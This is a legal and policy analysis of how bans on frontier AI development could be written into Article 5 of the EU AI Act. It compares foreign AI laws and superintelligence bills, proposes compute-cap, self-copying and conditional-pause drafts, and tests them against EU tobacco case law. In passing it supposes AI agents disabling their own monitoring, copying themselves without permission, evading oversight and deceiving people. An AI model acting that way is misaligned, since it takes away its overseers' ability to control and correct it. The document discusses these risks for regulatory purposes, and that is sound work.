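Brazil's bill would ban autonomous weapons, which Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not mention. El Venezolano News describes the ban as covering AI in weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Of the items in the four lists, this one is most obviously connected with loss of human control, because it applies only when no person makes the decision. It also shows that legislators can include a catastrophic danger in a list otherwise concerned with privacy and manipulation, which supports the scale reading of such lists.

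The comparison is limited because the weapons ban covers finished systems with a known function, while a general-purpose model in training does not select targets. Campaigners have also doubted how strict the Brazilian ban would be, and Direitos na Rede called the provisions in the preliminary draft surprisingly permissive. In many countries, such a ban would not cover militaries, the most likely buyers, since both the EU and Vietnam exclude systems that serve only military purposes. Peru's 2025 regulation on AI bars autonomous lethal capability only in civilian settings.

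Article 7 of Vietnam's AI law bans "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying human oversight, intervention, and control mechanisms" that the law requires. A company that removed the stop button from a high-risk system to save money would break this rule, and an engineer who faked the monitoring logs might too.

The ban is harder to apply to an AI agent that switches off its own monitoring. The law applies to organisations and individuals, so an authority would have to blame the developer or the company running the agent, and perhaps show that it had allowed this. It's also unclear whether safeguards that a laboratory uses during training count as mechanisms the law provides for. The law's detailed oversight duties concern high-risk systems, although one of its general principles is human oversight of all AI systems' decisions and actions. Even read broadly, the ban protects existing controls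 and does not stop a company from building a system that people would find difficult to control.

Kazakhstan's AI law divides systems into low, medium and high autonomy. It defines a highly autonomous system as one whose decisions no person can correct or cancel, either by design or because it's technically impossible. The definition is in Article 17, one paragraph before the list of prohibitions, but the list doesn't include highly autonomous systems. The law leaves the rules for these systems to other legislation.

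This makes sense, because the definition would cover an AI-based airbag controller, which makes an irreversible decision in milliseconds, and banning airbags would be absurd. A rule about losing control of a frontier system therefore also has to address what the system can do when it acts on its own. Draft B does this by naming self-copying, which none of the four lists mentions.

### Countries that left the list out

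South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates AI in detail but has no equivalent of the bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It sets duties for generative AI and for "high-impact" systems, which are roughly the EU's high-risk ones. It also requires safety measures for systems trained with more compute than a threshold the government sets by decree.

South Korea's law is relevant to draft A because it already relies on the same measurement of training runs as the compute cap would. So far, a developer that passes the threshold has to identify and reduce risks, and may then carry on. A government that wanted a cap could keep the measuring method and would only need to change the consequence of passing the threshold.

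Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote AI research and use. It has no list of banned practices and no penalties. The government can investigate and give guidance, but otherwise relies on existing laws.

### Treaties and recommendations

International texts also focus on uses of AI. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Article 16(4) requires each country that joins to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with those values.

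This clause only requires countries to assess whether a moratorium is needed, and each country decides for itself which uses are incompatible. A country that makes the assessment and finds no incompatible uses has complied. The clause also applies only to uses, so a pause in training is not among the measures countries must consider. These limits make it a weaker starting point for draft C, the conditional pause, than its explicit mention of a moratorium suggests.

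The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It could therefore apply before release if a laboratory tested a self-copying agent on a network connected to the internet. The country would then have to address the risks of that testing, but would not have to forbid training the model. Countries may also go further than the treaty requires, so it would not prevent a cap on frontier development.

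UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adopted in November 2021, states that nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not hand over life-and-death decisions to AI. The recommendation is not binding on governments. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal at the time, so a country that bans social scoring today did not necessarily get the idea from Article 5 of that law.

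### What other countries copied

The risk levels and conformity assessments in Vietnam's AI law clearly resemble the EU's, but most of its list of prohibited practices does not. Lawyers often describe foreign AI laws as copies of the European one, and these judgements are informed, but they are about whole laws. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* describes much of the Vietnamese law's conceptual framework as lifted from the EU AI Act. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo, calls the Brazilian bill "largely inspired" by European legislation and explains that the jurists who drafted it had studied other countries' laws.

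Shared wording is better evidence that a particular ban was borrowed. Article 5 bans scoring people on their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. The Texas ban uses the same three adjectives and, like Article 5, refers to both bad treatment in an unrelated context and unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Kazakhstan's version also covers classification "over a certain period of time", another phrase from Article 5. Texas and Kazakhstan are unlikely to have arrived at this language independently, though either could have taken it from an intermediate source, such as another state's bill.

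Laws can contain similar bans without one having copied another, as the bans on child sexual abuse material show. Brazil's Senate put such a ban in its bill in December 2024, Texas passed one in June 2025, and the EU added its own in July 2026. Brazil and Texas acted too early to have copied the EU's list, and nothing suggests that the EU copied them. Nearly every country already treats this material as a serious crime, which is enough to explain the similarity.

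Brazil, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have versions of the EU's bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits the vulnerable, while Texas has a narrow ban on incitement. Chile's government included the manipulation and exploitation bans in its 2024 AI bill, under the EU's label of unacceptable risk. Bans on social scoring are almost as widespread but cover less than the EU's. Those in Brazil and Texas apply only to government, and Kazakhstan's allows any exception provided for in another law, so its parliament could authorise a state scoring system.

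Other jurisdictions have been less likely to adopt the EU's restrictions on police and employers. Kazakhstan and Vietnam do not ban police from using live facial recognition or predicting crime. Brazil's bill would ban predicting crime but, according to El Venezolano News, would still permit live biometric identification. The EU bans reading workers' emotions, whereas Kazakhstan requires consent for emotion recognition in any setting, so employers there can use it on staff who agree. Texas restricts the "untargeted gathering of images", a phrase that echoes the EU's ban on face scraping, but only by government bodies and only if the gathering would violate someone's rights.

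None of these places has used its list to limit frontier development, but that doesn't show as clearly as it may seem that such a list couldn't include a limit. The EU proposed the template for these lists in April 2021, before most legislators had any reason to think about frontier models, and countries that copied it inherited its gaps. Several of them also want to attract AI companies or build large models of their own, so they may have left frontier development off their lists because they wanted more of it.

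Legislators outside the EU have already tried two of the changes that draft B needs. They have banned "developing" certain systems, and they have defined banned systems by their capabilities. But the bans on development usually require a bad purpose, and when a law names capabilities, its other provisions suggest that it is still a ban on practices.

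## Writing a limit on frontier development as a prohibited practice

Legislators outside the EU have banned developing some AI systems, but none has put a limit on frontier development into a list of prohibited practices. Campaigners, researchers and a few politicians have drafted such limits as separate bills and treaties. Most of these drafts concern superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. Their drafters faced the same choices as anyone adding an item to Article 5: what the rule covers, which acts it prohibits, where the threshold is, who is exempt, and when the ban ends.

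### The proposals so far

The shortest text is the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Its single sentence, given in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026, and they will probably miss that deadline. In July 2026, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human-rights organisation, was still asking the co-chairs of an international dialogue on AI to mention red lines in the dialogue's official outcomes. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a Geneva event said that people first needed a shared understanding of what a red line is.

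In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, wrote a full treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

Two national bills followed in September 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI. Their one-page summary is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

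| Proposal | What people may not do | Where the line is | When the ban ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Develop superintelligence | Not defined in the sentence itself | When there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Treaty draft | Train large models, or heavily retrain existing ones | Training above 10^24 FLOP; retraining above 10^23 | A technical body can adjust the numbers |
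| US bill: ban | Develop or deploy superintelligence | Human-level ability across many fields, or the ability to disempower humanity | Never |
| US bill: pause | Develop advanced AI | Reportedly 10^25 operations | When a new department has its rules and reviews in place |
| UK bill: ban | Develop, deploy or operate superintelligence | The ability to overpower the state's own authorities | Never |
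| UK bill: automated research | Let AI systems do much of AI research on their own | What the AI decides without human approval | Never |

Neither the British bill nor the American ones are close to becoming law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual British MPs rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The second reading was due on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that the American bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee afterward. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them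 in January 2027.

### A system, a model, a training run or a building

Article 5 covers AI systems, so a rule about a system would fit its wording most easily. Systems are also what cause the harm. But a ban on one product would leave developers free to use the same model in another, and during training there may be no system at all. ControlAI's bill avoids this problem by defining an AI system as anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, whether or not it has an interface. That probably covers a half-trained model, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary software.

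A rule about models addresses people's worries more directly, because the capabilities are in the model. But a company can build a model from existing ones by retraining an old model, merging two, or training a small one on a large one's answers. The drafter has to define when a model counts as new, or companies will reset the count by renaming an old one.

A limit on training runs can be applied in advance, because the people planning a run know roughly how much compute they have booked. But a run is also easy to split. A company barred from a single run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP can do one of 6 × 10^26, save the model, and start a second run from there. The limit therefore needs to add up all the compute that went into the model, which turns it back into a limit on models.

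In March 2026, Sanders also introduced a bill to impose a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). His office's published draft defines an AI data centre by its buildings, server racks and other fixed equipment at a single site (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). Data centres are the most visible target for a limit because they are too large to hide, and a court can order their builders to stop.

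A limit on building data centres has two weaknesses as a limit on frontier models. Developers can still train new models in existing data centres. It also attracts supporters with other concerns. Under Sanders's bill, as LegisLetter's *S. 4214* summarises it, the later law would have to give communities a say over new projects, prevent environmental harm and keep electricity bills from rising. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres passed in restrictive form in November, mostly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A legislature could resolve these complaints and lift the moratorium without making the models any safer.

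### Training, improving, keeping, releasing

A ban on releasing a dangerous model needs the fewest changes to Article 5, which already covers supply and use. The ban can also cover publishing the model's weights. A 2025 US bill on testing advanced AI defines "deploy" to include open-source release, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. But a ban on release does not address a model that escapes, is stolen or causes harm inside the company, and these risks are among the main reasons to want a limit on development.

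A ban on training deals with those cases. Its weakness is that much of the improvement now comes after the main training run, in post-training, when developers fine-tune the model and reward it for good answers. The treaty draft has a separate limit on post-training for models that exist before the treaty starts. Its drafters accept that nobody can stop people using these models, because the weights are already on thousands of computers. They think preventing large modifications is feasible, because those take a lot of computing.

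Banning possession goes furthest. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The British bill requires a court to order the forfeiture and destruction of a convicted developer's weights, data, code and hardware. A possession ban makes sense for a model that is dangerous merely by existing, but it is poorly suited to anything people have already copied, and it treats someone with a copy on an old hard drive the same as a laboratory. Destruction would also remove the evidence researchers need to learn how the model went wrong, although the British bill lets a court keep items for an investigation.

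### Compute as the line

Draft treaties most often define the limit by compute. The idea goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The drafters at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say compute is practical because operations are relatively easy to define and measure, and because it is an available proxy for what they want to prevent.

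Proposals differ on the compute threshold. *Taking control* (2023) recommended starting at 10^24 FLOP and observed that most AI development uses far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Bilge in which only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with a further threshold at 2.5 × 10^25. LegisLetter gives a threshold of 10^26 for the 2025 testing bill, which would require developers to take part in federal tests but would not cap the size of a run. According to Landes, the American pause starts at 10^25. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government in January about an international moratorium, but he did not specify a threshold.

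 The most useful comparison is *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which sets out eight proposals side by side. Four of them name numbers:

| Proposal | Banned above | Regulated above | Banned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher (the treaty draft) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

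The speed limits can restrict a training run more than the limit on total compute does. At 10^20 FLOP per second, a cluster reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. At 10^19, it needs more than three years. A developer under Miotti's limits who wanted to finish in 100 days could use less than 9 × 10^25 FLOP, far below the total allowed. Draft A, the compute cap, has the same total but no speed limit, so it is much looser.

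What these lines would have stopped is harder to establish, because most leading companies no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the run. Its estimates up to 2025, along with a figure that Meta published for its own model, give this rough picture:

| Line | Models above it, with approximate compute |
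|---|---|
| 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and every model below |
| 10^25 | GPT-4 (2 × 10^25), Llama 3.1 405B (4 × 10^25) and every model below |
| 10^26 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 (both around 5 × 10^26) |
| 10^27 | None |

Some of the closed models of 2026 may be above 10^27, but outsiders can't tell because comparable figures are lacking. By the older figures, the American pause would cover any new model half the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, while draft A would have allowed every model in the table.

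As training becomes more efficient, developers can also build more capable models without exceeding a fixed compute cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^27 FLOP would achieve what had taken 8 × 10^27 at the start. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, used about a sixth of the compute and did better on standard tests. The ban on sexual imagery began to apply 378 days after the Commission proposed the bill that came to include it. Over a period that long, the same trend would loosen a fixed cap by a factor of nearly three.

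*Taking control* and the treaty draft both deal with this by letting an expert body change the number. Article 5 has no such mechanism, but another part of the AI Act does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can change that figure by delegated act.

Draft A also doesn't specify whether "train" includes post-training. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under the limit, then uses 4 × 10^26 more to reward it for solving hard problems. The total of 1.3 × 10^27 breaks the rule only if the second stage counts. A drafter could borrow the method in a recital of the AI Act, which counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data towards the 10^25 figure. But a limit on training compute would still not cover letting a finished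 model compute for longer before each answer, which can also make it more capable.

### Capability as the line

A limit based on capability avoids this arithmetic, but its drafters have to describe the dangerous AI in words. Sanders and Casar's own documents show how hard that is. Their one-page summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

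The summary and the press release differ widely. Chatbots on sale today arguably match people at a broad range of written tasks, such as translating, summarising and programming, so a ban using the summary's definition might already cover them. The press release describes something that may not exist yet.

The same bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Any fluent language model can write a convincing lie on request, so without a threshold the deception item would cover nearly all language models.

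ControlAI defines superintelligence by the effects it could have, as a system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This describes well what ControlAI fears, but it is a bad test because nobody can safely check whether a system could defeat the army. ControlAI therefore adds four testable "precursor skills": cyberattacks, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. A skill counts only if the AI exercises it with little real human direction.

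Either the developer or an authority would still have to test the model, and each has a weakness. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An authority is more independent but needs access to the model and staff who can elicit its capabilities. Failing to elicit a capability is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, because a better prompt or some extra training may succeed.

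The British bill lets inspectors test a system without the company watching and forbid the company from keeping the test's design. This is sensible, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Under the bill, test scores count as evidence but never as conclusive proof. An improvement is "material" if an expert would call it a meaningful increase, so a company has to predict that expert's opinion before it starts.

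The deeper problem is that, as with draft B, a developer may have committed the offence before any test reveals the capability. ControlAI would therefore regulate the developer's conduct during training. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions, such as filtering the training data and not rewarding the model for forbidden skills. A developer who ignored them would normally count as reckless, and recklessly risking superintelligence would be a crime. A separate scheme would protect people who report accidental results, so that nobody hides a bad test.

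This works better than a plain ban on a capability, but it makes the rule much broader than its title. The precautions must also cover skills that could transfer to the forbidden ones, such as programming, since a model that writes better software will probably be better at breaking into it. If a precursor skill improves materially, the bill presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence. The developer of a better coding assistant could therefore have to show a court that it took enough care. ControlAI's bill only requires providers to keep records of compute and report on it, but these clauses might restrict general-purpose models more tightly than a compute cap would.

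Draft B, the ban on self-copying systems, could forbid either an act or an ability. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives an act, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", as an example of a red line. Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes an example about an ability, covering systems "capable of" replicating themselves without explicit human authorisation. A rule on the ability needs a test that people trust, but it applies early enough to help, while a rule on the act applies only after a copy has got out.

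### The developer's goal as the line

Intent is the easiest line to apply in advance because a developer knows its own goal from the first day, and applying it requires no numerical threshold or test. It also seems promising because many leading AI companies openly state that they want to build superintelligence in the coming decade, according to the text accompanying the Statement on Superintelligence, quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

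If a ban depended on developers' stated goals, they would stop stating the prohibited goal once the ban took effect. As under Texas's intent-based bans, a company with a harmless stated goal could train an identical model, and prosecutors would have to search its emails to show what its engineers intended.

The British bill tries to close this gap by also covering recklessness. A developer who did not aim at superintelligence is still guilty if its work carried a substantial risk of producing it and a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. For the intentional offence, the bill also rules out the defences that the developer hoped for benefits, followed a voluntary code, or was doing research for some other purpose.

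Its ban on automated AI research is more precise, because it names an activity. Developers may not aim to have AI systems carry out AI research "to a substantial extent" when the systems shape the goals, designs or methods and no person has approved these before each important stage. The approval condition has a loophole. For the four skills, "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but the clause on automated research has no such wording, so an engineer who clicks "approve" at every stage without reading anything might keep a laboratory within the law. The clause may also cover too much, including programs that search for good model designs on their own, which have been in use for years and cause little concern.

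### Who is exempt

The British bill binds the government itself and has no exemption for research, while the AI Act excludes military uses, pure science, and development before release. Anyone moving a frontier limit into Article 5 would have to decide which of these exclusions to keep.

Three further exemptions have some support. One is for safety researchers, who need to be able to build or keep risky models in order to study them. Draft B in particular makes no sense without permission to test for self-copying. But most frontier laboratories describe themselves as doing safety research, so they could claim this exemption too. ControlAI handles this problem well with a clause under which courts judging recklessness count precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence but disregard those designed to manage its risks.

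Narrow systems are another candidate for exemption. Casar is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs and stressed that his bill would not pause all AI. Draft A has no such exemption, so it would cap a very large model that predicts the weather or the shape of proteins. Limiting the rule to general-purpose models would fix this but would lead to arguments over which models are general-purpose.

Bilge's joint laboratory would be a third kind of exemption. *Taking control* proposes a similar body called MAGIC. Both would let research continue in one place that many governments supervise. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build at all would object that a single laboratory only changes where the work happens. Others would object that it puts an enormous amount of power in one institution.

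### When the ban ends

The conditional pause in Draft C lasts until an authority finds a model safe. Real proposals include several other ways to end a pause, and most of them can end it too early or too late.

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its ban only with "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in". This is clear enough as a political demand, but as a legal condition it would need someone to measure both. The organisers' own poll found that 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi, but the statement does not specify whether 64% in favour of *lifting* the ban would be strong enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that would prohibit the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". That is closer to something an engineer could demonstrate,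 but whoever is in charge would decide what counts as "adequate".

Sanders and Casar would end their pause once the new department is running and has set rules and review processes. Anyone can check whether this has happened, but it has little to do with whether the models are safe. A government that opposed the pause could set up the department quickly and issue minimal rules. A Congress that refused to fund the department would keep the pause going indefinitely without ever voting for it.

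The most careful mechanism is in the British bill, though it applies to individual companies. A minister may order a company to stop an activity if one of its systems has reached, or is approaching, a dangerous level of a precursor skill, even if the company has broken no rule. The minister must first consider whether a milder measure would be enough. The order lasts six months at most, and the minister can renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament written reasons. The minister therefore has to justify the restriction every six months, whereas draft C leaves the burden on the developer indefinitely.

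### The case against any such limit

The most common objection is that a country that stops alone will fall behind. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. Roll Call reports that some people, including some in the tech industry, also oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

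The objection is strong against draft A if only the EU adopts it, since none of the laboratories behind the largest models in the compute table is European. Both national bills reflect part of the objection, because each requires its government to pursue a worldwide ban. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, goes further, arguing that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban. Agreeing in practice is harder, because the main reason a government gives for racing is that it does not trust the others to stop.

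Other critics accept the danger but prefer a different response. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government is considering narrower measures on national security. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". He favours an enforceable deal between the United States and China.

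The industry is divided. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress, and the penalties don't improve its chances. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves them.

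### The three drafts, rewritten

The versions below follow the style of Article 5, where each item completes the phrase "the following AI practices shall be prohibited". They keep each draft's aim, and the numbers are still illustrative.

Draft A, the compute cap:

> starting or continuing to train a general-purpose AI model in the Union where the total computation used, including pre-training, the generation of training data, fine-tuning and the training of any earlier model on which it is based, exceeds 10^27 floating-point operations, except for changes to an existing model that use less than 10^23

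Adding up the compute from all stages means the rule covers split training runs and heavy post-training. The exception, which uses the number from the treaty draft, protects someone who makes small changes to a large open-weight model. The word "continuing" lets an authority intervene partway through a training run. The rule still does not cover a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one trained abroad, and it needs a way to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

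Draft B, the capability ban:

> (i) developing an AI system with the aim that it copy itself to computers without the permission of those who control them and keep operating there without human direction;
>
> (ii) continuing to train such a system, supplying it or using it, once its developer knows or should know that it is able to do this, unless safeguards reliably prevent it; testing in an isolated environment is not prohibited

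Point (ii) deals with the timing problem. Discovering the ability is lawful, and the developer breaks the ban only by continuing as before. The words "should know" cover companies that avoid testing. The permission test excludes cloud software that adds copies on its owner's machines. The draft omits the word "reproducible", which appears in the 2026 ban on sexual imagery, because a single escape may be enough. The draft can't prevent a system from copying itself before anyone has tested it.

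Draft C, the conditional pause:

> training a general-purpose AI model beyond 10^26 floating-point operations, and again beyond each doubling of that amount, before the Commission has found, on the basis of tests at that stage, that the model is unable to copy itself without permission, to evade human oversight or to give substantial help in making weapons of mass destruction, or that safeguards reliably prevent this

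Replacing the word "safe" with a list of dangers gives the Commission something definite to decide and lets a company prepare for the decision. A separate paragraph would have to set a deadline for the decision, require written reasons for a refusal, and make the Commission review each refusal after six months, as the British bill does with its orders. Legislators would also have to choose what happens when the Commission misses its deadline. Treating a missed deadline as approval would let dangerous models through when the office is overworked. Treating it as a refusal fits better with a prohibition, but delay alone could then stop a company, which would at least need a quick route to court.

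Each draft would need changes elsewhere in the AI Act:

| Provision of the AI Act | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1), which lists the people the Act applies to: add those who train or develop before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 2(6), the exclusion for pure science: narrow it, if public laboratories are to be covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Article 2(8), the exclusion for development before release: add an exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
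| Article 3, definitions: include unreleased models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 3, definitions: add new terms | Total computation | Self-copying; isolated environment | Total computation; evading oversight |
| Article 5(1): cover models as well as systems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Article 5(1): add new acts | Start or continue training | Develop; continue training | Train beyond a threshold |
| A power for the Commission to change the number | Yes | No | Yes |
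| A procedure for deciding individual cases | No | No | Yes |

The exclusion for military and national security purposes would remain under all three drafts unless legislators changed it too. Draft B is the only one that legislators could cut down to fit the Act almost as it stands. If they deleted point (i) and the words "continuing to train such a system", the rest would prohibit only supply and use, and they would not need to amend Article 2. A laboratory could then keep training a system it knew could copy itself, as long as it did not supply or use it.

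## Whether the EU has the legal power to ban development

The EU may legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the treaties, and the Court of Justice can annul a law that goes further. Even if legislators passed every amendment that the three redrafted rules need, the Court could annul them on this ground.

The AI Act has two legal bases, meaning the treaty articles that authorise it, both in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Article 114 lets Parliament and the Council harmonise national laws to make the internal market work, meaning the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. Article 16 lets them make rules on personal data. In Recital 3 of the Act, the European Union (2024) justifies using Article 114 by the danger that diverging national rules would fragment the market. Article 16 is the basis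 for only a few rules on police use of AI, such as the limits on live facial recognition.

A compute cap applies regardless of the data a model is trained on, so Article 16 does not provide a legal basis for it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the 2026 ban on sexual imagery also relied on Article 114 alone.

Writers on EU law differ on how much legislation Article 114 can support. Braun and Harasimiuk, in *AI Act*, call it the Act's natural legal basis and note that the uniform rules announced in the preamble cover developing AI as well as marketing and using it. *Competing European Values under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2024) observes that legislators regularly rely on it in areas that mainly concern democracy, such as media freedom. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research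 body, sees it more as a constraint and describes the Act as "trammelled" by internal market law.

### Why selling fits better than training

If France banned the sale of models trained with more than 10^27 FLOP and Germany allowed it, a German company could not sell such a model in France. A single EU rule, even a ban, would remove that obstacle because every company would face the same conditions throughout the EU.

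If France banned only the *training* of such models, the German company would train its model in Germany and sell it in Paris as before, so no product would stop at the border. But French developers would be at a disadvantage, and a Belgian company could not rent a French data centre for a very large training run, which is an obstacle to trade in services. Supporters of an EU training ban would have to rely on effects like these, which are harder to prove than the fact that customs or a court has turned a product away.

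### What the tobacco cases allow

Most of the Court's rulings on bans under Article 114 concern tobacco. Delhomme writes in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court* that tobacco has shaped internal market law "in incomparable ways". Older judgments cite the article as 100a or 95, its numbers in earlier treaties.

**Advertising (2000).** A 1998 directive banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. Germany sued, and the Court annulled the whole directive. In its judgment, reproduced in the CVCE archive, the Court held that the EU does not have "a general power to regulate the internal market". A law under this article must genuinely aim to improve the market's conditions. Differences between national laws are not enough to justify one. Obstacles to trade must exist or be likely, and the law must be designed to prevent them.

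The Court thought a ban on tobacco advertisements in magazines would have been valid, because magazines cross borders and governments were tightening their rules on tobacco advertising. But banning advertisements on parasols and ashtrays in cafés did nothing for trade. The directive also let each country keep stricter rules and did not guarantee free movement for products that complied. *Scope of EC Harmonising Powers Revisited* reads the ruling as requiring a positive effect on trade between member states. On that reading, a limit on frontier development would face a problem, because a training run stays in one place, as café advertisements do.

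Under the judgment, the EU can also legislate to remove distortions of competition, but only if they are appreciable. The Court gave differences in production costs as an example, and noted that sports events had moved away from countries that banned tobacco sponsorship. Developers moving their data centres from a country with a cap to one without would be a similar distortion. But the Court held that the effect on sports events could justify banning only some kinds of sponsorship, so the size of a distortion limits how broad a ban can be.

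A 2001 EU directive set maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide for cigarettes. It banned both the sale of cigarettes above those limits in the EU and their manufacture there, even for export. Tobacco companies objected that a ban on making cigarettes for other continents did nothing for the European market. In *The Queen v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court of Justice accepted that the manufacturing ban did not directly improve the market, but upheld it. The court reasoned that legislators may add such a ban to stop people from circumventing a valid ban on sales, and that cigarettes made for export might be brought back illegally.

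This is the closest of the tobacco cases to a ban on development, and the Court did not demand strong evidence. It accepted that nobody could measure the illegal trade precisely and that smugglers mainly wanted to avoid tax. The Court found it enough that cigarettes are well suited to smuggling and that the new limits would foreseeably encourage more of it.

Snus is ground tobacco that people place between the gum and the lip. When the EU banned its sale in 1992, two member states had already done so and a third had adopted a ban. Sweden negotiated an exemption when it joined. The Court of Justice upheld the ban in two cases on the same day in 2004. In one of them, *Arnold André GmbH & Co. KG v Landrat des Kreises Herford*, it held that a market measure may consist in "provisionally or definitively prohibiting the marketing of a product". A law can therefore serve the internal market even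 if it ends trade in the product it covers.

A 2014 directive banned flavoured tobacco, including menthol cigarettes, from May 2020. Poland argued that this shut a whole product out of the market, according to EU Law Radar, and tobacco companies brought their own case. The Court of Justice rejected both challenges in 2016. It repeated the tests from the earlier rulings and added that legislators have discretion over the method, particularly in technically complex fields. The companies denied that menthol attracts young people, but an extract in Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Brands SARL et al. v. Secretary of State for Health* shows that this did not matter, because legislators could apply one rule to all such flavours.

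### Applying the tests to the drafts

No court has ruled on a cap, ban or pause in AI training, so the rest of this argument is inference from tobacco.

The hardest requirement for all three drafts to meet is that member states' laws diverge or are likely to. The superintelligence bills in Britain and the United States do not count because neither country is in the EU. Supporters would need to show that member states were adopting or planning their own limits on training.

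The AI Act may itself prevent member states from adopting divergent bans on training. Under its first recital, they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* argues that the Act's primary effect is probably to displace national power over AI.

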